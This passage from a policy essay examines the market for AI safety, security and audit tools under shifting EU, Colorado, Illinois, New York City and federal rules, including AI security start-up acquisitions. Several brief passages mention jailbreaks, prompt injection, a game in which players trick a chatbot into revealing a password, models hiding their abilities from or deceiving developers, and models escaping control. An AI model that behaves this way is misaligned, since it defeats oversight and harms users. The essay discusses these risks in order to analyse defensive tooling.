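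Outside auditors lost less business to the postponement than its size suggests. Among the uses postponed to December 2027, the AI Act provides for designated outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. If the duties had started on time, a maker of hiring software might have bought tools for testing or record-keeping, but it could still have assessed its own compliance.

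### The standards still missing

By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, supported the high-risk duties. It describes the quality management system that a company needs to control and document how it develops and maintains its AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on October 14. Consultants and software vendors can now build products around the standard, but it concerns how a company organises its work more than how well its AI performs.

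Other counts can make progress look faster. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government factsheet, lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 in development. The published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, neither of which would show a vendor how to build a compliance tool.

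Standards for logging and cybersecurity matter more to toolmakers. In June 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listed January 12, 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* listed May 30, 2027 for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to official citation. At that pace, companies could rely on the logging standard from about the start of September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. The logging draft reached public consultation more than 15 months after its listed due date, so a further three-month delay would not be surprising.

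Developers of general-purpose models have even less to follow. The European Parliament briefing says that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but doing so doesn't give them a presumption of compliance.

Companies may also doubt the new dates, since the EU has already moved them once. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. If companies thought there was a one in four chance of another delay, the toolmaker in the earlier example would still wait.

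### A duty that kept its date

The EU treated the marking of AI-generated content differently. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text had to start marking the output on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. *AI Act State of Play* (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission also published guidance on the Act's transparency duties in May.

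If doubt about dates were the main obstacle, sales of marking tools should have grown faster in 2026 than sales of tools for the postponed duties. Comparing the two would be a good test, but Gartner's forecast has no separate segment for marking.

Even a firm date may not produce many sales. The marking duty falls on providers of generative AI, and the largest can develop their own marks. No one knows exactly how much editing a mark must survive, either. The July regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice on marking through a formal legal act, noting that such codes give no presumption of compliance anyway.

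The same regulation created another reason to buy safety tools. Since December 2, it has banned AI systems intended to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation suggests filters and abuse-detection tools, among other safeguards. Makers of image generators had just over four months to prepare, which shows that the EU can quickly create a legal need for filters. But the makers still have to judge what a regulator will consider adequate.

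### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was supposed to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which are written analyses of how a system might harm people. Vendors could sell software and advice for both.

Colorado's AI Act was in doubt from the day Governor Jared Polis signed it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that Polis called for amendments because the law created a "complex compliance regime". Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), but the state postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Then xAI, the company that makes the Grok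 models, challenged the law in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being.

On May 1, Colorado legislators introduced a bill to replace the 2024 law, and Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A vendor that had spent two years preparing for the 2024 law would have had 13 days' notice of the final change, though earlier delays would have warned it that a change was coming.

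The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must tell their business customers about a system's intended uses, training data and limitations. Companies that use the system must tell the people affected about it, and must explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them. Those people can ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. Developers and the companies using their systems must keep records for at least three years.

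But the law drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. A vendor can still sell software for sending notices, organising human reviews and storing records, but Colorado no longer gives companies a legal reason to buy an impact-assessment tool.

Companies may also put off buying a tool until they receive a warning. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Waiting is risky, though, because a company that knowingly or repeatedly breaks the law may not get those 60 days.

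Duties begin on January 1, 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for the rules that explain parts of them. The office published an interim draft on October 6. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this left businesses with "nothing concrete to plan against" and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

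Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups also complained about the short timetable. These groups represent companies that would bear the costs, so they would probably want more time in any case. But their complaint about planning is fair, because companies could not start preparing for the final rules until shortly before they had to obey them.

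| Law | Which rules apply | When they start | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Mostly settled, but some product rules are still to come | December 2027 and August 2028 | One harmonised standard; others in development |
| EU marking duty | Settled | Already in force | Guidance, but no presumption of compliance |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Settled by statute | January 2027 | Rules still in draft in October 2026 |

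### Federal efforts to override state laws

American vendors also have to consider whether a state law will survive federal opposition. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticising Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override would have to come from Congress or the courts.

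The threat of an override can matter even if none comes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects Colorado's change of course with wider concerns about overregulation, which also appeared in the federal efforts and the EU's delay. If governments influence one another in this way, a vendor can't protect itself just by selling in several jurisdictions, because their laws may weaken at the same time.

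The federal effort remains unfinished. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a review of the year published on November 25, still summed it up as "Washington Taking Aim". Meanwhile, states have kept making rules, including Illinois's audit law.

The possibility of a federal override adds to a vendor's uncertainty. Suppose the toolmaker from the earlier example is 90% sure that a state will keep its law, which would be enough to make it build now. If it also sees a 20% chance that the federal government will override the law, the chance that the law stays in force falls to 72%, and the toolmaker waits.

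A national law would not necessarily help vendors. If Congress replaced state duties with a single national duty, vendors could design one product for the whole country. If it banned the state duties without replacing them, vendors would have certainty but fewer customers.

### Did vendors lose sales?

There is little direct evidence that these delays caused vendors to lose sales, change their products or close. The clearest comes from *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which reported in January that the proposed delay was slowing companies' investment in compliance and unsettling the young profession of AI governance. Nobody knew then whether the proposal would pass, which fits the theory that uncertainty holds back spending. But this is one report about customers' spending, and companies spending less on compliance could just as easily be hiring fewer lawyers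 or other staff as buying fewer tools.

Banks also welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in June in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. CDEI's survey suggests that banks are a plausible example of customers who hold back because of unclear rules. But a bank that dislikes a legal duty would welcome a delay even if uncertainty had not stopped it from buying anything.

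After the EU delay became law, Gartner still expected spending on AI governance platforms to grow quickly. Sales might have grown even faster without the delay, but a global forecast can't show this. Vendors could find out by comparing their sales to European customers with their sales elsewhere, before and after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

Even a clear drop in European sales would not prove that uncertainty caused it. If everyone had known since 2024 that the duties would start in December 2027, vendors would probably still have sold few compliance tools in early 2026. Sales delayed by a later start date are evidence that demand depends on legal duties. Uncertainty explains only the further sales that vendors lose because customers don't trust the date or don't understand the rules.

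### Would firmer rules sell more tools?

Supporters of the EU's delay argue that a law without standards would have made companies buy the wrong tools. If 100 companies each bought a £100,000 logging tool and the eventual standard forced 40 to replace it, those 40 would waste £4 million in total. Some might then distrust the next vendor. The EU similarly justified the delay by saying that the original date risked significantly increasing compliance costs.

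This is a good argument for waiting only if the standards arrive in time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. The Commission's original plan would have protected companies better from missing standards, but it would have left them unsure when the rules would apply. The EU chose fixed dates instead, which reduces that uncertainty but risks prolonging the uncertainty about standards.

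Rules can also be fixed too early. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping a final vote on drafts that received a positive response in consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. A known weakness could therefore stay in a standard that companies follow to show compliance. Vendors would build their tools around that standard, and customers would have little reason to pay for better ones.

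The danger is greatest for tests of advanced models, which can become outdated within months. It is much smaller for logs, notices and lists of a company's AI systems, where the methods are well understood. Governments could set firm rules for these now and revise the rules for testing more often.

Legal uncertainty can even create customers. A company that doesn't know which laws will apply may pay for advice or for a tool that would help under any of them. The analyst firm Verdantix predicts in *The Omnibus Might’ve Parked The EU AI Act For Now* that, despite the delay, customers will question AI suppliers about bias testing, security and model robustness. Bertuzzi reports that experts saw advantages for companies that prepared early.

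Suppose a company can list all its AI systems for £50,000 now, or for £150,000 in a rush once a law is certain. It should pay now if it thinks the chance of needing the list is above one in three. The maker of the £3 million compliance tool needed to be 81% sure. The same uncertain law could therefore persuade a customer to buy a cheap, general tool while discouraging a vendor from building an expensive one for that law alone.

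## The case that the market is already growing without help

Companies kept buying some AI safety tools while governments rewrote their AI laws. Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company, sells Prisma AIRS, a product that finds a customer's AI systems, tests them for weaknesses and blocks attacks on them. Prisma AIRS had about 100 customers at the end of January 2026, according to Barchart's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, and more than 1,000 by November. Between those dates, Colorado repealed its AI Act and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems.

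People who think the barriers are overstated find this unsurprising. New products sell first to customers who already have a problem and a budget for solving it, and large companies have had security teams for decades. On this view, a tool that doesn't sell probably solves a problem that no paying customer has.

### Five start-ups that found a buyer

Academics at Harvard founded Robust Intelligence in 2019, according to *Robust Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The company sold a filter called the AI Firewall and software that automatically attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The networking company Cisco invested in the start-up and then bought it. An update to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) records that the purchase was completed in September 2024. SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* reports that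 the start-up had announced $44 million in funding and that the price was not disclosed. Robust Intelligence's work is now at the core of Cisco's security product, AI Defense.

Protect AI, a Seattle company founded in 2022, helped customers monitor the components of their machine learning systems. Palo Alto Networks bought it in 2025 and added its technology to Prisma AIRS. When the deal closed, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said that demand came from finance, government, healthcare, manufacturing and retail. It did not disclose the price, but GeekWire's sources put it above $500 million, and SecurityWeek cited an Israeli newspaper's estimate of $650 million to $700 million.

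Such estimates can be far off. When the Israeli security company Check Point bought Lakera in late 2025, Ynet's *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* reported an estimated price. In its annual results, Check Point (2026) reported paying about $190 million in net cash. The figures may not be comparable, because net cash excludes any cash Lakera held and any payment in shares.

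AI specialists from Google and Meta founded Lakera in 2021. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* describes its two main products: Lakera Red, which assesses an AI system before launch, and Lakera Guard, which protects it in use. Lakera had also collected more than 80 million attack patterns from Gandalf, its public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. A customer could hardly have collected these itself.

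F5, which sells software for securing and speeding up applications, announced in September 2025 that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million in cash. That was more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). CalypsoAI's chief executive, Donnchadh Casey, said that customers used its software to test their AI systems by attacking them, limit what the systems could do, and monitor them. F5's announcement, which Al Bawaba reprinted as *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI to bring advanced AI guardrails to large enterprises*, also used regulation as a selling point, promising that audit logs would make it easier to comply with the EU AI Act.

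Promptfoo, which makes software that developers use to test AI applications, grew fastest. The software includes a free open-source version. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo say that they started the company in 2024 and that 130,000 developers now use the software each month, with users at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. Promptfoo had only 23 staff, too few for an audit firm that tailors its work to each client to serve that many people.

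| Start-up | Founded | Known funding | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | 2019 | $44m | Cisco, 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Lakera | 2021 | $21m in its 2024 round | Check Point, 2025 | About $190m net cash |
| Protect AI | 2022 | $60m in its 2024 round | Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | Undisclosed; press estimates of $500m to $700m |
| CalypsoAI | – | Under $45m | F5, 2025 | $180m |
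| Promptfoo | 2024 | Over $23m | OpenAI, 2026 | Undisclosed; reportedly valued at $86m in 2025 |

The figure for Lakera's funding comes from CRN's *Check Point To Buy AI Cybersecurity Startup Lakera*, and the Promptfoo figures come from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

Robust Intelligence was sold five years after it was founded, Lakera after four, Protect AI after three and Promptfoo after two. Ynet also lists purchases by the security companies Cato Networks, SentinelOne and Tenable. Check Point announced in February 2026 that it was buying Cyata, which tracks and controls AI agents, and in May Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes AI gateways. These examples can't show what share of AI safety companies find a buyer, because start-ups that run out of money rarely announce it.

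### Why security tools get past the barriers

A security tool mostly protects the company that pays for it. In the earlier example, a £150,000 tool prevented £200,000 of harm a year. A company would buy that tool if it would otherwise bear at least three-quarters of the harm itself. A leak of its trade secrets could easily meet that condition, but an unfair rejection of a job applicant probably would not.

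Testing tools can also help a company earn money sooner. Webster and D'Angelo report that the need to test for security, safety and other behavioural risks was the biggest obstacle to large companies launching AI products. Suppose a new product would earn £100,000 a month, but the security team won't approve it without three more months of checks. A £150,000 tool that lets the team approve it now would allow the company to earn £300,000 during those three months, even if nobody ever attacks the product.

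Buyers can judge some security tools for themselves, too. If a testing tool makes a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's balance, the bank can see without a certificate that the tool has found something. Free software makes this easier, because a developer can try it before anyone asks for a budget. This weakens Akerlof's "lemons" problem but doesn't remove it, because the bank still can't tell how many weaknesses the tool missed. It also can't assume that Lakera's detection rate, which ITPro gives as above 98%, would hold for its own traffic.

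Legal uncertainty also matters less to a start-up that blocks prompt injection than to one that sells compliance documents.

### What customers actually pay

Palo Alto Networks provides the best available evidence of sales because it reports annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of active subscriptions) for Prisma AIRS.

| End of quarter | Prisma AIRS customers | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
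| January 2026 | About 100 | – |
| April 2026 | Over 300 | – |
| July 2026 | Over 800 | Over $100m |
| October 2026 | Over 1,000 | Nearly $170m |

The average Prisma AIRS customer was paying about $170,000 a year by October, up from roughly $125,000 in July. Some pay far more, including a payments company that committed a "high seven figures" sum as part of a $53 million deal. The July figures are from Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) and the October ones are from the following call, in which Palo Alto Networks (2026) called Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in its history. These contracts with large businesses make it hard to claim that nobody will pay for AI safety tools.

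They are still a small part of what those businesses spend on security. Prisma AIRS brings in less than 2% of the $9.73 billion in recurring revenue that Palo Alto Networks earns from its newer security products. At most about 1 in 70 of the company's nearly 70,000 network security customers had bought Prisma AIRS by October.

Most of the other 98% has little to do with making AI systems safe. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against criminals who use AI to attack ordinary computer systems, and its executives say such attacks are driving demand. In the spring, more than 1,200 customers asked to meet the company about AI-related defence. A customer may then buy a better firewall but no tool for checking its own chatbot. Any count of "AI security" sales that includes such purchases will overstate the market for AI safety tools.

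The revenue of Prisma AIRS is also hard to interpret. Some of it comes from products that Palo Alto Networks bought, so not all of the revenue growth comes from growth in demand. And when a customer signs one large contract for many products, the seller has some freedom in how it divides the price among them. A renewal is better evidence of demand than a first purchase, since by then the customer knows whether it uses the tool. But Prisma AIRS has been on general sale for only five quarters, so many of its customers may not yet have had to decide whether to renew.

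### Funding rounds are bets on future sales

The case for a growing market often relies on how much investors have put into it, but investors pay for what a company might become. If they think a start-up has a 1 in 10 chance of being worth $1 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, they may value it at close to $100 million before it has any customers.

Purchase prices have the same weakness. In November 2026 Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which trains AI models for businesses. About $500 million of that pays for cash and computing that Applied Compute already owns. The remaining $4 billion is around 40 times Applied Compute's annualised revenue, so nearly all of the price depends on sales it has not yet made.

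A large company can also afford an acquisition that fails. F5's revenue was $780 million in its latest quarter, so CalypsoAI cost it about three weeks' revenue. Even $500 million for Protect AI would have been less than half a percent of Palo Alto Networks' market value at the time. When the price is so small relative to the buyer, acquiring a start-up can be sensible insurance against a rival buying it first, whether or not customers are asking for the product yet.

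Still, the purchases matter to the next start-up. The Social Market Foundation paper argued that firms hesitate to invest in AI safety tools because demand may never arrive. But a founder who expects to sell the company to Cisco or F5 needs to convince only one large buyer, which can then find the thousands of customers. Gartner expects more such purchases, and it expects established suppliers to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which leaves new companies the most room in application security and usage control. The prospect of a sale encourages investors to fund security tools, but it doesn't help a start-up whose work no security company wants.

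### Which kinds of safety sell

Security and safety overlap. A bank that buys a filter to avoid embarrassment may also stop its chatbot from helping a fraudster, and the fraudster's intended victims benefit without paying. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Promptfoo deal, it listed the risks the software would help companies find: prompt injections, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), data leaks, misuse of tools, and agents that break company policy. Several of these can hurt outsiders as well as the company that buys the software.

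However, customers decide what to test for, and they will do so to suit themselves. A company can set a strict limit on leaks of its own data and a loose one on answers that would harm strangers, and its policy may not mention bias against job applicants. Vendors could show how common this is by publishing which tests their customers run. If most customers ran only the tests for data leaks and prompt injection, growing sales would be weak evidence of demand for safety in the wider sense.

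None of the five start-ups became known for selling alignment research. Customers for techniques from interpretability or model training have wanted them for more familiar problems. Goodfire, a start-up built on interpretability research, worked with the Japanese internet company Rakuten in 2025 on probes that detect personal information in messages to its AI agents. The probes read a model's activations, which turned out to be a cheap way to deal with Rakuten's privacy problem.

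Applied Compute works on post-training, the stage that most shapes how a finished model behaves, though it is not a safety company. Its revenue passed $100 million a year within 18 months of its founding. Customers get a model that is adapted to their business and runs under their control. Companies will evidently pay a great deal to change a model's behavior when the change makes it more useful to them. This is encouraging for reliability research, but much less so for research on whether a model would deceive its developer, which an ordinary business has no obvious reason to buy.

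Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, expects this to change. He told investors in November that AI security has to move beyond watching and blocking towards trust in the model itself, and that companies will hesitate to give AI their most important work until they can rely on how it behaves. He was explaining a $4.5 billion purchase, so he had a reason to describe a large future market. But his argument also implies that today's products, including his own, do not yet provide that trust.

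### After the sale

Acquisition by a large supplier is probably the quickest way for tools that block attacks to spread. A start-up with a good filter may need years to win its first thousand customers. Check Point says it protects more than 100,000 organisations, so it would reach a thousand if 1% of them added Lakera's products. Those organisations have already approved Check Point as a supplier, so they avoid a slow round of legal and security checks.

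Bundling can make the market look smaller than it is. If a supplier includes a filter in the price of a larger product, more companies will use the filter, but nobody will record a separate sale of it.

Promptfoo is a harder case, because its new owner, OpenAI, makes models that the software tests. A company might use Promptfoo to decide whether OpenAI's model or a competitor's is safer for its customers, and OpenAI would profit if its own model were chosen. Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep the software open source and to keep supporting other providers' models. The open code makes this promise somewhat more credible, because outsiders can inspect the tests and could continue the project themselves if OpenAI neglected it. But they would need money to keep the attacks up to date, and Promptfoo's investors no longer have a reason to provide it.

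How much OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo matters depends on what the customer needs. Developers looking for faults in their own products have little reason to care who owns the testing software, and OpenAI plans to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, where more developers will come across them. But regulators and insurers want an opinion from someone with no stake in the result, so Promptfoo can no longer provide third-party assurance when it tests an OpenAI agent.

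The other four buyers seem safer owners, since none of them depends on selling AI models. That may change for Palo Alto Networks, which plans, with Applied Compute, to train and run models for its customers. Because its Prisma AIRS product checks models for weaknesses, the company would then be inspecting some of its own work.

### Work that may suit non-profits and public bodies better

Some safety work might never suit a company, however fast the market grows. Suppose a £2 million study would reveal a dangerous ability in a new model and prevent £10 million of expected harm, spread across millions of people. No single person or business gains enough to pay for it. Once the results are public, everyone can use them for free, but keeping them secret to sell them would remove most of the benefit.

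Independence is another reason to keep such work out of the market. METR, the non-profit evaluator, publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. A commercial auditor that wanted its contract renewed would have been tempted to soften its disagreement. The UK's AI Security Institute has a different advantage. As part of the government, it can draw on expertise about weapons and cyberattacks that the state would be unlikely to share with a start-up.

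Neither body is wholly independent of the companies it examines. METR needs developers to give it access, and it relied on credits for OpenAI's own models when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A government institute answers to ministers, who may want AI companies to invest in the country.

The main reply to this argument is that a company that charges for each evaluation earns more when there are more models to evaluate, while a grant stays the same size. An institute with £20 million a year could carry out 20 evaluations at £1 million each. If 60 models needed evaluating, it would have to leave 40 unevaluated or spend a third as much on each. METR is already overstretched, and nobody expects it to check every hospital's diagnostic software or every employer's hiring tool.

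Public and non-profit researchers could instead develop and publish the tests, and companies could run them for a fee. This would work for prompt injection tests, which thousands of businesses would pay for. But a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities from its developer would have only a handful of customers, all of whom could run it themselves, so someone else would have to pay for an outsider to run it.

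## Does a duty to be audited create a working market?

Security tools can sell without a legal requirement, but independent audits mostly sell when a regulator, insurer or customer asks for one. Governments could create demand by requiring audits. If the main obstacle is weak demand or legal uncertainty, a firm requirement should attract good auditors, but if the methods are immature, companies will mostly buy paperwork. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, long enough to see what employers bought.

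### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that relies on such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

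The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, below the rule's 0.8, has complied.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for these audits the way a job seeker would. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search 391 employers, picked at random from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, leading providers of internships, and employers already known to have published an audit. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, going through its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

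They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The rate among similar companies may be lower, because the list deliberately included some employers with audits.

The law was only four months old at the time, but another year made little difference. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 audit reports by early November 2024. These included audits for roughly ten Fortune 500 companies, or about 2% of the list. An industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track job applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but the gap is still very wide.

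### Why so few audits appeared

An employer that has published no audit has not necessarily broken the law. It may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that they are not covered. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each, needs an audit. If it lowered the score's weight to 30% and raised the other two to 35% each, it would no longer need one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

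An employer can also stop using the software. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had avoided them too. A duty to audit a product can therefore shrink the market for it and, as a result, the market for audits.

Employers that do pay for an audit have a reason to hide a bad result. A low ratio doesn't break the city's law, but a federal regulator or a rejected applicant could use it as evidence of discrimination. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study, which Wright and colleagues cite, said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports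 were that low. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the researchers could not prove it.

Few employers had reason to fear being caught. The city waited for complaints, but applicants rarely know what software an employer uses or how much weight it carries. When the New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the right department. That department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they examined the same 32. Their December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm DLA Piper.

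One violation that lasts all year can cost an employer at most $547,500. By a rough calculation, if an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cares only about the fine should buy one when it sees more than about a 4% chance of paying the maximum. If publishing the result would also add $50,000 to its expected legal costs, the chance has to exceed about 13%. An employer with no audit is unlikely to think the risk is that high, because the department found one problem in 32 companies and looks only at those that have published something.

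The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. A large increase in published audits over the next year or two would be good evidence that weak enforcement was holding sales back.

### What employers bought

The audit firm Eticas responded to the law by building ITACA_144, software that adapts its broader method for auditing bias to the city's requirements. Its founder and its lead data scientist describe the work in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). This is a seller's account, but it shows that a legal duty can turn a tailored service into a product. The law encourages a narrower product, however, because a customer that needs only the ratios on the city's list has little reason to pay for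 the broader audit.

The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained 116 audits. At $20,000 each, those audits would have earned the whole industry about $2.3 million over 16 months. Unpublished audits would add to that, but it is still little incentive to enter a new profession.

Many of the audits were also poor. Gerchick and colleagues found missing demographic data, unclear ways of combining results, and questionable use of test data in place of records of real applicants. Missing data alone can change a result. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women state their sex, and the software selects 500 of the men and 420 of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 200 men and 200 women leave the question blank, and the software selects 100 of these men and 40 of these women. When everyone is counted, the software selects 50% of men and about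 38% of women, so the ratio is 0.77.

Immature technology cannot explain much of this, because dividing one selection rate by another is simple. People who expected the law to produce paperwork were largely right, but they misjudged the cause. Employers had little reason to buy any audit, and almost none to buy a better one than the law required. Wright and colleagues see some benefit in the law because it makes employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them.

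### Illinois sets a clearer scope

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law avoids New York's problem of scope by setting numerical thresholds that a company can't easily dispute. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

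These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

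From January 1, 2028, each company must hire an outside auditor every year. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write that the audit covers the developer's obligations under the act, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the text, which limits the audit to the section on frameworks. On that reading, an auditor would check whether the company has a proper framework and follows it, but not whether it reports incidents on time.

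Auditors have a much stronger right of access in Illinois than in New York, where employers usually rent their hiring software and neither they nor their auditors can see how it works. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an Illinois developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, though it can set rules for security and confidentiality. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

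Officials receive the redacted copy too. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so a regulator may struggle to tell whether a developer removed something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

The fine for skipping an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. METR reportedly put the cost of a rigorous two-month investigation at more than $10 million, so a developer would not pay for one just to avoid the fine. It could buy a cheaper audit of its procedures to avoid the fine, which is closer to what the law requires. Large developers would also want to avoid the publicity of breaking a safety law.

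Illinois's audit law will not create many customers. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year, they would spend $20 million, less than 1% of what Gartner expects organisations to spend on securing AI in 2026. Auditors also have to prepare for 2028 without knowing whether the law will last. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit duty may make the law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than similar laws in California and New York. After the EU's delay and Colorado's repeal, an auditor might reasonably wait before hiring.

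### California starts with the auditors

California has begun to organise the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

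Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the bills were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". For now, audits are voluntary. A registry may help companies find an auditor, much as Britain's planned professional certification would, but it doesn't give them a reason to buy an audit if they see no benefit in one.

There is still a good argument for setting up a way to recognise competent auditors before requiring audits. If a state requires audits first, companies will hire whoever is available, and the cheapest firms may set the standard for everyone else. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. The risk is that auditors will not register until someone wants to hire them.

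### A federal bill that waits for supply

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the most expensive kind of assessment compulsory only after the government had licensed at least one organisation able to do it. The largest developers would then have up to a year to hire one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of duty. A developer counts as "large" if, over any three-year period, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. A developer counts as "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion. It would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate and to report at least every six months.

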